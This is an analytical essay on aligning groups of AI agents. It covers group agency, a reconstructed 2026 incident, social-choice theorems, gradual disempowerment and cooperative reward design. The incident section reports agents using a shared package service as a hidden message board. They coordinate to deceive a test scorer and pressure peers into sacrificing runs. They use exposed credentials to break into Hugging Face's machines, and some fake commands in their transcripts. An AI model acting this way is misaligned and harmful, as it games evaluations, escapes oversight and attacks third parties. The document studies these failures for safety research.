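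## When a group behaves like an agent with its own goals

The failures described so far can be explained by what a group's members did in combination, without supposing that the group had goals of its own. Parfit left open whether a group can be an agent in its own right, and Hammond and colleagues list "emergent agency" among their risk factors. If a group can have goals that none of its members has, a developer who examines each member separately will not find those goals. Developers would then need to align the group as well as its members.

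### What would make a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups really are agents. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out their account before rejecting it. List and Pettit build on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the idea that a system is an agent, whatever it is made of, if the best way to predict its behaviour is to assume that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them rationally. Most people predict a chess program by asking which move would help it win, and they may predict a company by asking what would raise its profits.

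For a group to be predictable in this way, its members must be able to act on its behalf, its attitudes must be consistent with one another, and it must reliably form true beliefs from the evidence it has.

Acting together does not by itself make a group an agent with its own goals. Two people who carry a sofa upstairs share an intention, but on Michael Bratman's account that intention exists only in their two minds. List and Pettit therefore need an example in which the group's attitudes differ from those of its members.

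### Three agents and an invoice

Suppose a firm has three agents decide whether to pay an invoice. The firm's rule is to pay if and only if the goods arrived and the price is right.

| | The goods arrived | The price is right | Pay the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent applies the rule correctly to its own beliefs. But different majorities hold that the goods arrived, that the price is right and that the firm shouldn't pay. Together these views contradict the rule, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

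Majority voting isn't the only procedure with this problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are logically connected, as these are, no procedure can meet all four of these conditions:

- It works for any consistent and complete set of opinions that the members might hold.
- It always gives the group a consistent and complete set of judgements.
- It gives every member equal weight.
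- It settles each question only by the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

One way to avoid the inconsistency is to require a larger majority, which for three questions means more than two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the agents then disagree with each of the group's judgements, so at least one agent agrees with all three. Since that agent's judgements are consistent, the group's are too. But every vote in the example splits two to one, so the agents would decide nothing. Giving one agent more weight would also work, but the group would then ignore some of what the others know.

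List and Pettit prefer to drop the last condition. If the agents vote only on the two premises and derive the conclusion, the firm pays, but if they vote only on the conclusion, it doesn't. The choice of procedure therefore reverses the decision even though the three agents' opinions stay the same, and List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes are not reducible to those of its members.

Pettit has a more striking example, in which the rule also requires that the budget covers the invoice, and each agent thinks a different one of the three conditions fails. If the agents vote on each condition separately, every condition passes by two votes to one and the firm pays, although all three agents think it shouldn't. Retraining the agents to be more careful about payments wouldn't help, because each of them already opposes this one. The firm would have to change the procedure.

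### The reply that only individuals have goals

Moen objects that List and Pettit assume the members vote sincerely. Suppose agent B in the original example cares most about stopping the payment. If the agents vote on the premises, B can do so by claiming that the goods never arrived. The agents then vote two to one that the goods didn't arrive, and the firm doesn't pay. That is now the group's official belief, although two of its three members think the goods did arrive. This makes little sense as the belief of a rational group, but it is easy to understand once we know what B wants. Moen concludes that social explanations should refer only to individual agents, and points out that no voting procedure can guarantee sincere votes.

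Alexander and Morley (2021) argue in *Accounting for groups* that the conditions in List and Pettit's proof are neither a natural description of how groups form judgements nor natural requirements on how groups should form them.

Moen's objection may apply less to AI agents than to people, because agents with the same principal often have no stake in the outcome and so no reason to misreport their opinions. The more serious difficulty for List and Pettit seems to be that, even if all three agents vote sincerely, anyone who knows their opinions and the procedure can predict the payment without attributing a belief to the group.

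A developer can ask where a correction would have to be made without settling the philosophical question. If a group would keep pursuing an aim after any one of its members was corrected or removed, it makes sense to treat the group itself as something to align. In the invoice example, the voting procedure keeps the result in place. In a less formal group, a shared record of plans might do the same.

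### How isolated agents found one another

The best test of these ideas so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

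OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 95% of those later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given these programs looked for other ways to pass, and many turned to an internal service that supplied software packages. All the agents used the same copy of this service, so they could see traces of one another.

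On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the service to leave a note asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging notes. One of them reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Other agents had already left similar notes during training in May, beginning with a request for a missing file, according to OpenAI's technical report. Staff who responded to a security alert on June 27 noticed that agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It restarted its tests on July 7, and new boards appeared the next day.

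### Roles, rules and sacrifices

The agents on the board soon shared a goal. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't found its flag in the intended way, so they set out to deceive the scorer. OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

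About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, which let it run longer. The founder gave it a file of notes and let it take over. This successor sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with the successor.

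The agents also made rules for themselves. A "HOLD" asked others to leave something alone, a "VETO" blocked a proposal, and some resources had an "owner". In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding after the file disappeared. A colleague with a copy hesitated to replace it, considered what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the colleague. The rules didn't always work so well. Another agent invited vetoes to a risky proposal but gave the others only about 40 seconds to reply.

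Some agents gave up their own chances to help the others. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could learn little about how the scorer worked by experimenting on its own run. But it could arrange for the results to reach the board after its run had ended. Other experiments risked making an agent's own task impossible to complete. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One recruit was told that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. Another still had a very large budget but believed that the scorer would disqualify it anyway. "Our own utility maybe already near zero", it reasoned. "Sacrifice rational." Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in such experiments.

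Not every agent put the group first. The agent that had invented this way of studying the scorer prepared its own experiment, but removed it minutes before submitting because it decided the experiment was too likely to spoil its result.

### Seven hundred attackers and one refusal

The attack grew out of the work on the scorer. Agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier tests that would show how the scoring worked. On July 10, one of them found working login credentials that other people had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. The next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private data, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join. About 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41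 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
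| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought it might help them pass their own test, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. The one quoted near the beginning was among them, but it continued because its peers were taking part. Another had gained access to a cloud service and noted that there were no HOLDs on it, so it considered itself free to look around. It had started to use the board's rules to decide what it was allowed to do.

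Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but went on exploring them. In one case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using an account it had no right to use, and asked the board for consent. A second agent, which had probably joined the attack itself, objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first gave up the idea.

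None of the agents alerted a human, though between three and six considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. A few posted warnings on the board instead.

### Worse members or a worse group?

William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, offers two overlapping explanations. Contact with the board may have made each agent more misaligned. Alternatively, one can regard the swarm itself as an agent that was less aligned than its members.

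Some evidence supports the second reading. The group still aimed to deceive the scorer after its founder stopped leading it, because the founder could hand over its notes. Members acted on the group's behalf, some to their own detriment. The group could also correct its beliefs. When one agent claimed to have found a pattern in the restarts that kept interrupting their work, others quickly showed that the claim was wrong. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's description of the incident as the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

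By List and Pettit's standards, however, the swarm was at best a poor agent. It never corrected its central mistake about the scorer, and some agents ignored the HOLDs that others relied on. There is also no sign that the group had an attitude its members lacked, as the group does in Pettit's version of the invoice example. Agents with impossible tasks already wanted to get past the scorer, and the board let them do it together. Bratman's account of shared intention describes this well without assuming a separate group mind. Even the sacrifices appear in the individual agents' reasoning, as decisions to help the others.

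The first reading is therefore simpler, and OpenAI leans toward it too. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company blamed four patterns, including "agents adopting goals from one another". The first reading would also be easier to test. Researchers could show the board's messages to each agent alone and see whether it joined in. De Marzo and colleagues predicted the behaviour of whole populations in a similar way.

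It is less clear whether the group's aim could outlast particular members, which is the practical test for treating a group as a subject of alignment. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, for unknown reasons. They included all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators, and the attack faded. That suggests the aim depended on particular members, but so many others stopped at the same moment that it's hard to be sure. On July 13, the remaining agents turned back to OpenAI's own package service, with a different agent coordinating them, and later arrivals found the board and adopted its conventions. Stopping any one agent would have achieved little while its notes stayed on the board for later agents to use.

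### Other possible causes

The incident is only weak evidence that aligned agents can form a misaligned group, mainly because the agents on the board were misbehaving before they joined. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The board's 1,200 members were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, and they were probably among the most willing to break the rules. Contact with each other may have given them an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway.

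The agents may also have been capable of something similar individually. OpenAI describes an agent that was looking for a missing file during training in May. After other searches failed, it used a Hugging Face credential that somebody had left exposed online. This was much less serious than the July attack, but the agent apparently did it without encouragement from other agents.

OpenAI had also loosened its safeguards to measure what the models could do. In July, it stated that all the models involved had "reduced cyber refusals". GPT-5.6 Sol ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, which Wijk and colleagues think would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. A model that refuses less should do so both alone and in a group, so the looser safeguards can't by themselves explain why a group would behave differently from its members. But they do mean that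 the members weren't the safeguarded agents that customers use.

The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring systems for these tests. That helps explain why the attack lasted for days, but not why the agents wanted to attack. Another possible cause is the internal model's training. OpenAI had trained it while agents were already using a message board, and had trained agents to work under the direction of others, which may have taught them to defer.

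To separate the effect of the group from all this, one would have to compare the agents on the board with similar agents that never found it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do so, because their main set of transcripts contained only agents that had used the board. They had other limits too:

- They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine, and they agreed with the company on seven questions to answer. How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope.
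- OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, though they report that it cut nothing else important without saying so.
- They couldn't run the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
- At least 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked. The fakes they found were small and obvious, but they might have missed better ones.
- They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved. It made mistakes, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

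The last of these matters most for group agency, since an analyst that overstated the coordination would make a crowd look more like a single agent. The basic facts are better supported, because the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and found the agent responsible for nearly all of them.

### Do groups drift toward ambitious goals?

The swarm went to extraordinary lengths for the rather small goal of passing a test. Anderson conjectures that future swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons, which he calls formation, drift and selection, and admits that the evidence from this incident is mixed.

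Formation concerns which agents look for company. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, is less likely to succeed alone and so has more reason to recruit others. Suppose one agent in a hundred has an ambitious goal. If 90% of those agents get stuck and look for help, compared with 10% of the rest, the ambitious ones make up this share of the agents looking for help:

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%

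This is eight times their share of all agents, but most of the swarm still has modest goals. If models improve until agents with modest goals get stuck only 1% of the time, while ambitious agents get stuck as often as before, the ambitious agents' share rises to about 48%. Anderson therefore expects the effect to grow as models become more capable.

As he predicts, the agents in July looked for one another mainly after getting stuck. But they were stuck because somebody had given them impossible tasks. In May, one agent asked for help because it couldn't open a protein database. As long as developers accidentally set broken tasks, capable agents with ordinary goals will keep getting stuck.

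If agents in a swarm occasionally acquire new goals, the swarm's goals are supposed to drift, because agents with more ambitious goals will want more influence and will try harder to spread those goals. Anderson calls this step more speculative, and the incident gives it little support, since the swarm stayed focused on its tests throughout. Its methods did become more ambitious, from the founder asking for a hint to hundreds of agents breaking into another company three days later. That is worrying, but an agent willing to do almost anything to pass a test still has only the goal of passing it. Anderson also says that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones after accounting for how often agents try to spread them.

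If developers or an outage shut down some swarms, the survivors will tend to be those that are most persistent and hardest to notice. Anderson's example is that OpenAI erased the first message board and the agents eventually made another. But no swarm seems to have survived the erasure. New agents invented the board again, twice within about five hours, and the founder of the main board didn't know about the earlier one. This looks more like similar agents responding in the same way to similar tasks than like selection. A swarm could also be very hard to get rid of without being ambitious, if it wanted nothing more than a passing grade.

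Training could still produce selection over a longer period. Some OpenAI models encountered the message boards during training, and future models will almost certainly train on accounts of the incident. Anderson doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks repeated incidents could make each generation of models a little more inclined to form swarms.

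## From teams to societies: alignment at successive scales

OpenAI had launched every agent on the message board, so once it understood the attack, it had the authority to stop them all. Nobody has that kind of control over a market where thousands of firms run their own agents, or over a whole society. Agreeing on what a group should do, noticing when it fails and correcting the failure all become harder as the group grows.

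| Scale | Who sets the standard | Who can observe a failure | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its principal, within limits set by the developer and the law | The principal, who sees its work, and the developer, who can test it | The principal or the developer |
| A team under one owner | The owner | The owner, if somebody checks the combined result | The owner, who can change the agents, their roles or their rules |
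| A market or population with many owners | No single owner, though lawmakers and market operators set some rules | Someone with data from many firms, such as a regulator | Regulators and market operators, or the owners acting together |
| A society of people and agents | Everyone affected, through politics, law and custom | Many people, each of whom sees a part | Voters, governments and other institutions |

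In the last row, the institutions that should correct a failing society are part of it and may be failing too, a difficulty that the other rows mostly lack. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026) accordingly treats failures in how agents interact separately from failures in governance practices.

### A bakery chain at four scales

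Suppose a chain has ten bakeries, each with an agent that buys flour. The owner has told every agent to find the cheapest flour of good quality, and every agent does.

All ten agents choose the same mill. If that mill has a 5% chance of breaking down in a given year, the whole chain of bakeries has a 5% chance of running out of flour. If five bakeries used one mill and five used another with the same risk, and the breakdowns were independent, the chance of both mills failing in the same year would be 0.25%. The owner would gladly have paid a little more to split the orders this way, but each agent saw only its own orders.

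The owner now makes the agents split their orders between two mills and tells them to buy an extra month's supply whenever the harvest looks poor. The team does what its owner wants. However, the owners of nine rival chains have sensibly told their teams to stock up too. Each chain normally buys 100 tonnes of flour a month, and the mills can produce 1,100 tonnes in total. When forecasters predict a poor harvest, each of the ten teams orders 200 tonnes. Prices jump and some bakeries have to close, although nobody is eating more bread. An owner who cancelled the extra order would only make that chain more likely to run out.

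Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe similar herding among agents that trade electricity. Their evidence consists of invented scenarios, so it shows how such failures might happen but not how often they do.

Suppose a regulator then limits emergency orders, and the market runs smoothly again. Grain goes to whoever pays the most. If AI has taken over most paid work and many people have little income, a fuel company may outbid the mills that supply the bakeries. Every order is legal and every owner is satisfied, but people can't afford bread. The regulator can't fix this because it has no authority over wages or taxes.

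### Three people and three plans

The owner of the bakery chain could decide alone what the team should achieve. In a society, people may disagree even about what counts as success. Suppose a town council with three members has to choose how to protect the bread supply. It can keep a flour reserve, subsidise bread or build a mill.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
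| Ines | Reserve | Subsidy | Mill |
| Jonas | Subsidy | Mill | Reserve |
| Petra | Mill | Reserve | Subsidy |

Ines, Jonas and Petra sit on a council that must choose between a reserve, a subsidy and a mill. Ines and Petra prefer the reserve to the subsidy, and Ines and Jonas prefer the subsidy to the mill. But Jonas and Petra prefer the mill to the reserve, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whatever the council chooses, two members would prefer the same alternative, so an AI system told to do what the majority wants has no stable target.

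The order of voting then decides the result. If the council first votes between the subsidy and the mill, the subsidy wins but then loses to the reserve. If it starts with the reserve and the subsidy, it ends up building the mill.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Consider any rule that takes each person's ranking of three or more options and turns these rankings into one for the group. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

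- It works for every combination of rankings that people might have, and the group's ranking never goes round in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

List and Pettit's later theorem about connected yes-or-no questions has a similar form. Großmann cites Eckersley, who in 2018 used impossibility results from this field to argue that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement.

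Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect formula for combining rankings, but it still allows agreement in many cases. It doesn't show that cycles are common. If the council only had to choose the size of the reserve, and each member preferred sizes closer to their own favourite, majority voting would settle on the middle of the three favourites. The theorem also applies only to rules that ignore how strongly people feel. If the members scored each plan out of ten, adding up the scores would give a consistent ranking. But they would have to assume that one person's seven means the same as another's, and someone might exaggerate. If all three members think a plan is terrible compared with the others, they can exclude it. A standard that only excludes disasters is much easier to agree on than a complete ranking, and it may be enough for many safety purposes.

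Another option is to agree on a fair procedure instead of an outcome, as Gabriel and Keeling have proposed. Großmann finds this more plausible than seeking one correct set of values, but replies that people must then define a fair procedure. That is true, but people who disagree about the outcome may still accept the same voting rule.

Großmann also points out that AI can change the standard itself, an effect he calls "performative target shift". People who deal with AI systems every day may gradually become more willing to let them make decisions. A society might then approve of an arrangement that the same people would have rejected ten years earlier, and it isn't obvious which judgement should count.

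### Many principals and many systems

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classify situations by how many people delegate work and how many AI systems they delegate it to. One bakery with one agent is a "single/single" case, since a well-organised firm can count as one person. The chain is "single/multi", and the flour market is "multi/multi". A town whose residents share one system for managing traffic is "multi/single".

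Critch and Krueger wrote that most research on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with single/single delegation, in which one human delegates to one AI system. They expected this situation not to last, a view they call the multiplicity thesis. Once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, they argued, outsiders will want a share of the control, its creators may disagree about how to use it, and competitors will try to copy it. The spread of agents among rival developers and their customers fits the thesis well, although Critch and Krueger mainly had far more powerful systems in mind.

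The thesis doesn't imply that a world with many systems will go badly, and Critch and Krueger present a case for each side. An optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs from competing firms helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices. The crash is the closer analogy because it involved software, but prices recovered most of their losses the same day. Critch and Krueger conclude only that researchers should work on multi/multi problems before the world urgently needs the answers.

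### A process that no single agent drives

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tries to show how such a world could end in catastrophe without any one culprit. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may even be easier than persuading one member to.

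In his main story, about a "production web", companies automate their management to avoid falling behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing then trade more and more with one another, too fast for their boards or regulators to follow. For a while they sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. The story ends the same way in a variant where companies replace engineers before managers, and in another where banks keep up by automating too.

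Critch takes this as a sign that competitive pressure drives the outcome. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against marginalising people and reducing the pressure. But the variants are weak evidence that the process is robust, since he wrote them all and assumed strong competition in each.

Critics object that the companies in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because an aligned automated manager would use the company's wealth for its shareholders and would surely warn them before the drinking water ran out. A defender can answer that boards might give up control gradually, through a familiar social dilemma. Each board tells its manager to stop waiting for approval because rival boards have done so, although all of them would prefer that everyone waited. The manager is then following its instructions while helping to kill the people who gave them. It is aligned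 if the standard is the principal's instructions, but not if the standard is the principal's interests, so the two sides disagree partly about a definition.

They also disagree about how much a company would lose by staying answerable to people. Suppose a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of income it reinvests. Its rivals reinvest 99%, but it reinvests only 95% because it spends the rest on what its owners need. By the time the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, it will have grown by a factor of:

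10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

It has fallen somewhat behind its rivals but is still enormously rich. Suppose instead that waiting for human approval halves its growth rate. It then grows only 100-fold, and its size relative to its rivals falls to a hundredth of what it was. The production web is much more plausible if oversight slows growth that much, and nobody yet knows how much it will.

### Agents made of agents

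Economists and biologists routinely treat a firm or an animal as one agent even though it has many parts. Kulveit (2024) argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that AI alignment lacks a mathematical theory of such cases. He calls the whole a superagent and its parts subagents, such as a firm and its departments, a state and its citizens, or a body and its cells. Like List and Pettit, he uses Dennett's intentional stance to decide what counts as an agent.

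Kulveit wants a theory that describes superagents and their subagents with the same kind of mathematical object. It should be able to express, for example, a firm's goal of making its employees more loyal, or what it would mean for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. He compares current knowledge to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood a lot about conflict but had no common mathematics for it.

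This is a call for a theory and contains no results. A reviewer of the proposal offers a small model that shows one difficulty. In it, a choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. An agent that expects an opponent to exploit any pattern has good reason to choose by tossing a coin. If two agents both do this, each one's behaviour fits a goal, but no shared goal would make two separate coin tosses the single best plan for the pair. Some fixed pair of choices would always do at least as well, so the two agents don't combine into a single agent.

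*A Phylogeny of Agents* makes the related point that a fully automated firm could seem aligned when described as one kind of agent and misaligned when described as another. A better theory might settle such cases, or at least explain the disagreement.

Comparisons between groups of AI agents and organisms need care. The cells of a body have nearly the same genes and mostly depend on the body to pass them on, so evolution has given them a strong common interest, though some still become cancerous. A team of agents under one owner resembles a body in having a common interest, but agents working for ten rival bakery chains don't.

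### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "alignment" to whole economies, cultures and states, to mean how well these systems give people what they want. People keep them aligned partly through explicit actions such as votes, strikes and boycotts. Less visibly, the systems also stay aligned because they have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Consumers account for around 70% of spending in the US economy, and for over a century around 60% of output has gone to pay for labour.

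If AI does most of the work, both means weaken together. A strike has little effect when the firm can replace the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on automated firms has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and with automated police it has less reason to fear them. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues stress that a society can drift away from human interests while every AI system meets its own local goal.

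"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that even if a healthy state corrected the economy, for example by taxing automated firms and sharing out the money, this would only move the problem from the economy to the state. People would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them. Firms could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, as tobacco companies did for decades.

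Some steps of this argument are much better supported than others. Economies clearly depend on people today, but it is harder to show that this dependence is the main reason institutions serve them. The best evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. Many countries also support pensioners who no longer work, though pensioners vote and have relatives who do work. The last step, from weaker influence to a permanent loss of control, is a forecast. No economy has ever run without human labour, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to recognise how much the dependence matters.

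Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they leave out how people would react. He objects that in their account, feedback loops only make matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition or conflict. People respond to what they believe is coming, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of AI could therefore cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before AI itself does.

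This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and protest and explain why both might become less effective. Jedlička also doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He relies on historical analogies, which he describes as mainly heuristic.

Kulveit and colleagues propose "ecosystem alignment", which means aligning AI and institutions together. Researchers would measure how much influence people are losing, for instance by tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major business decisions it makes. People might also have AI delegates to argue for their interests. The group concedes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence, and that any rule that costs firms or countries a lot of money gives them a reason to evade it.

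### Would aligned advisers be enough?

Some critics think that AI systems that reliably served their users would largely solve the problem. Shareholders could ask their own AI advisers whether a planned change to a company's structure would take control away from shareholders. Governments could ask which treaties they needed. Few people knowingly vote to make themselves powerless, so on this view even selfish users with good advice would keep most of their power.

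*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow problem leaves time to respond. It concludes that most of the work can wait, because people will understand the problem much better once it begins and can use powerful AI to deal with it. In a reply to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another critic argues that corrigible systems would solve this kind of problem.

Good advice helps when people fail because they don't know what is coming. With honest advisers, the ten bakery owners would have foreseen the flour shortage, but those advisers might also have told each owner to order early, before the others did. To prevent the shortage, the advisers would have had to arrange an agreement that the owners could enforce. A few powerful governments may find such an agreement easier to reach than thousands of firms would, especially if the alternative is a disaster for all of them.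 Corrigibility has a similar limit, because each owner can stop their own chain's agents but loses by stopping them alone and has no right to stop anyone else's.

It also matters whom each agent serves. A worker's agent may give her excellent advice about keeping her job while her employer's agent works out how to replace her.

The case for waiting depends on whether people will still have the power to act when the danger becomes clear. Governments could ban the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer because they still controlled the companies that made them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that disempowerment would weaken people's means of correcting it. Neither side can point to a comparable case, but measuring human influence now would take few resources and be useful whichever side is right.

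### Does the work start again at each level?

Großmann argues that alignment "has to be re-established at each level of organization". He reasons that if a developer justifies releasing a model by its alignment, that alignment must hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems. If the group needs a separate test, then aligning each model has not guaranteed that the group is aligned. The same problem arises when groups of agents encounter people, institutions and new incentives.

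The bakery chain fits this description, since every repair worked at one scale and left a failure at the next. This is a convincing argument against guarantees, but we needn't start from nothing at each new level. Rules such as "don't lie" carry over from members to groups, and a regulator who can trust the agents' reports has a much easier job. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, a better model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams on two of the three kinds of task.

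Evidence about the step from groups to societies is thinner. Großmann cites a 2018 study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. A program sends more police to an area, the police record more crime there, and the program responds by sending still more. This cycle can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. The study shows that a decision system can distort the data it learns from, but it doesn't involve a group of aligned agents.

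Großmann agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects people and institutions will continue to mediate, but adds that institutions themselves respond to AI, sometimes in ways that create new risks. Many institutions rely on forms taking time to fill in. If everyone's agent can send hundreds of job applications in an afternoon, employers may need agents to reject most of them, and applicants may respond by sending more. Retraining the applicants' agents to serve their users better would probably increase the number of applications further.

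## Training agents to cooperate

Retraining the job applicants' agents might still help if it aimed at something other than serving each applicant better. A developer can train an agent on the results of its interactions with other agents. Most methods for this use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. The developer has to decide whose results count toward each agent's reward and which other agents it trains with.

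### One reward for the whole team

The simplest choice is to give every agent the same reward, based on the joint result. This turns any situation into a common-payoff game, so no agent gains by harming another. Shared reward suits a team with one owner, but each agent can infer very little from it about its own contribution.

Suppose ten agents each write one part of a program. Each part has a 50% chance of working, and the shared reward is the number of working parts. One agent tries a more careful method that raises its own chance to 70%. This adds an average of 0.2 to both the score for its own part and the team's score. The score for its own part has a standard deviation of about 0.5, but the team's score has one of about 1.6 because it also depends on the other nine parts. An agent rewarded on the team's score therefore needs roughly ten times as many attempts to learn that the method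 works as one rewarded on its own part.

Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. In 2017, Peter Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind described how it can also produce lazy agents. Once one agent does the job well, a second agent's clumsy early attempts mostly get in the way and lower the shared reward, so the second agent learns to do nothing.

A common remedy is the difference reward:

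agent's reward = team's result − team's result if this agent had taken a default action

The other agents' luck appears in both terms and cancels out. However, the developer needs a simulation, or a good estimate, of what would have happened otherwise. The remedy also can't get Regan's two agents to switch from neither pushing to the better outcome, in which both push. Whiff gets full credit for not pushing, because pushing alone would have made things worse.

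For language models, the estimate might come from a grader that reads a record of the work. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that agents could then earn more reward by claiming credit they don't deserve. In automated research, where every agent can see the others' changes to the code, an agent might learn to make its work hard to follow so that the others can't take credit for it.

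### Counting the other side's payoff

Agents with different principals can't simply share one reward, but each can count part of the other's payoff as its own. Let α be the weight on the other side's payoff and 1 − α the weight on the agent's own. In the prisoner's dilemma between the two research groups that share a computer, the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. An agent with a mixed reward sees these values instead:

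| | Other agent books what it needs | Other agent books extra |
|---|---|---|
| Book what its group needs | 3(1 − α) + 3α = 3 | 0(1 − α) + 5α = 5α |
| Book extra | 5(1 − α) + 0α = 5 − 5α | 1(1 − α) + 1α = 1 |

If the other agent holds back, holding back is at least as good as booking extra when 3 ≥ 5 − 5α, which means α must be at least 0.4. If the other agent books extra, holding back is at least as good when 5α ≥ 1, which means α must be at least 0.2. Holding back is therefore a best reply to either choice once α reaches 0.4, and it is strictly better than booking extra when α is above 0.4.

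Between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. A little concern for others can therefore leave two such agents in a stable but unequal arrangement, where one always books extra and the other always gives way.

An agent with an α of 0.5 is easy to exploit. When it meets a selfish agent, one that cares only about its own group, the selfish agent books extra. The considerate agent then values holding back at 2.5 and booking extra at 1, so it holds back every time. Its group gets 0 and the other group gets 5, so its principal would have been better off with a selfish agent.

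A developer could have the agent apply α only to partners that also apply it, but the agent would then have to identify those partners, as Regan's co-operators must.

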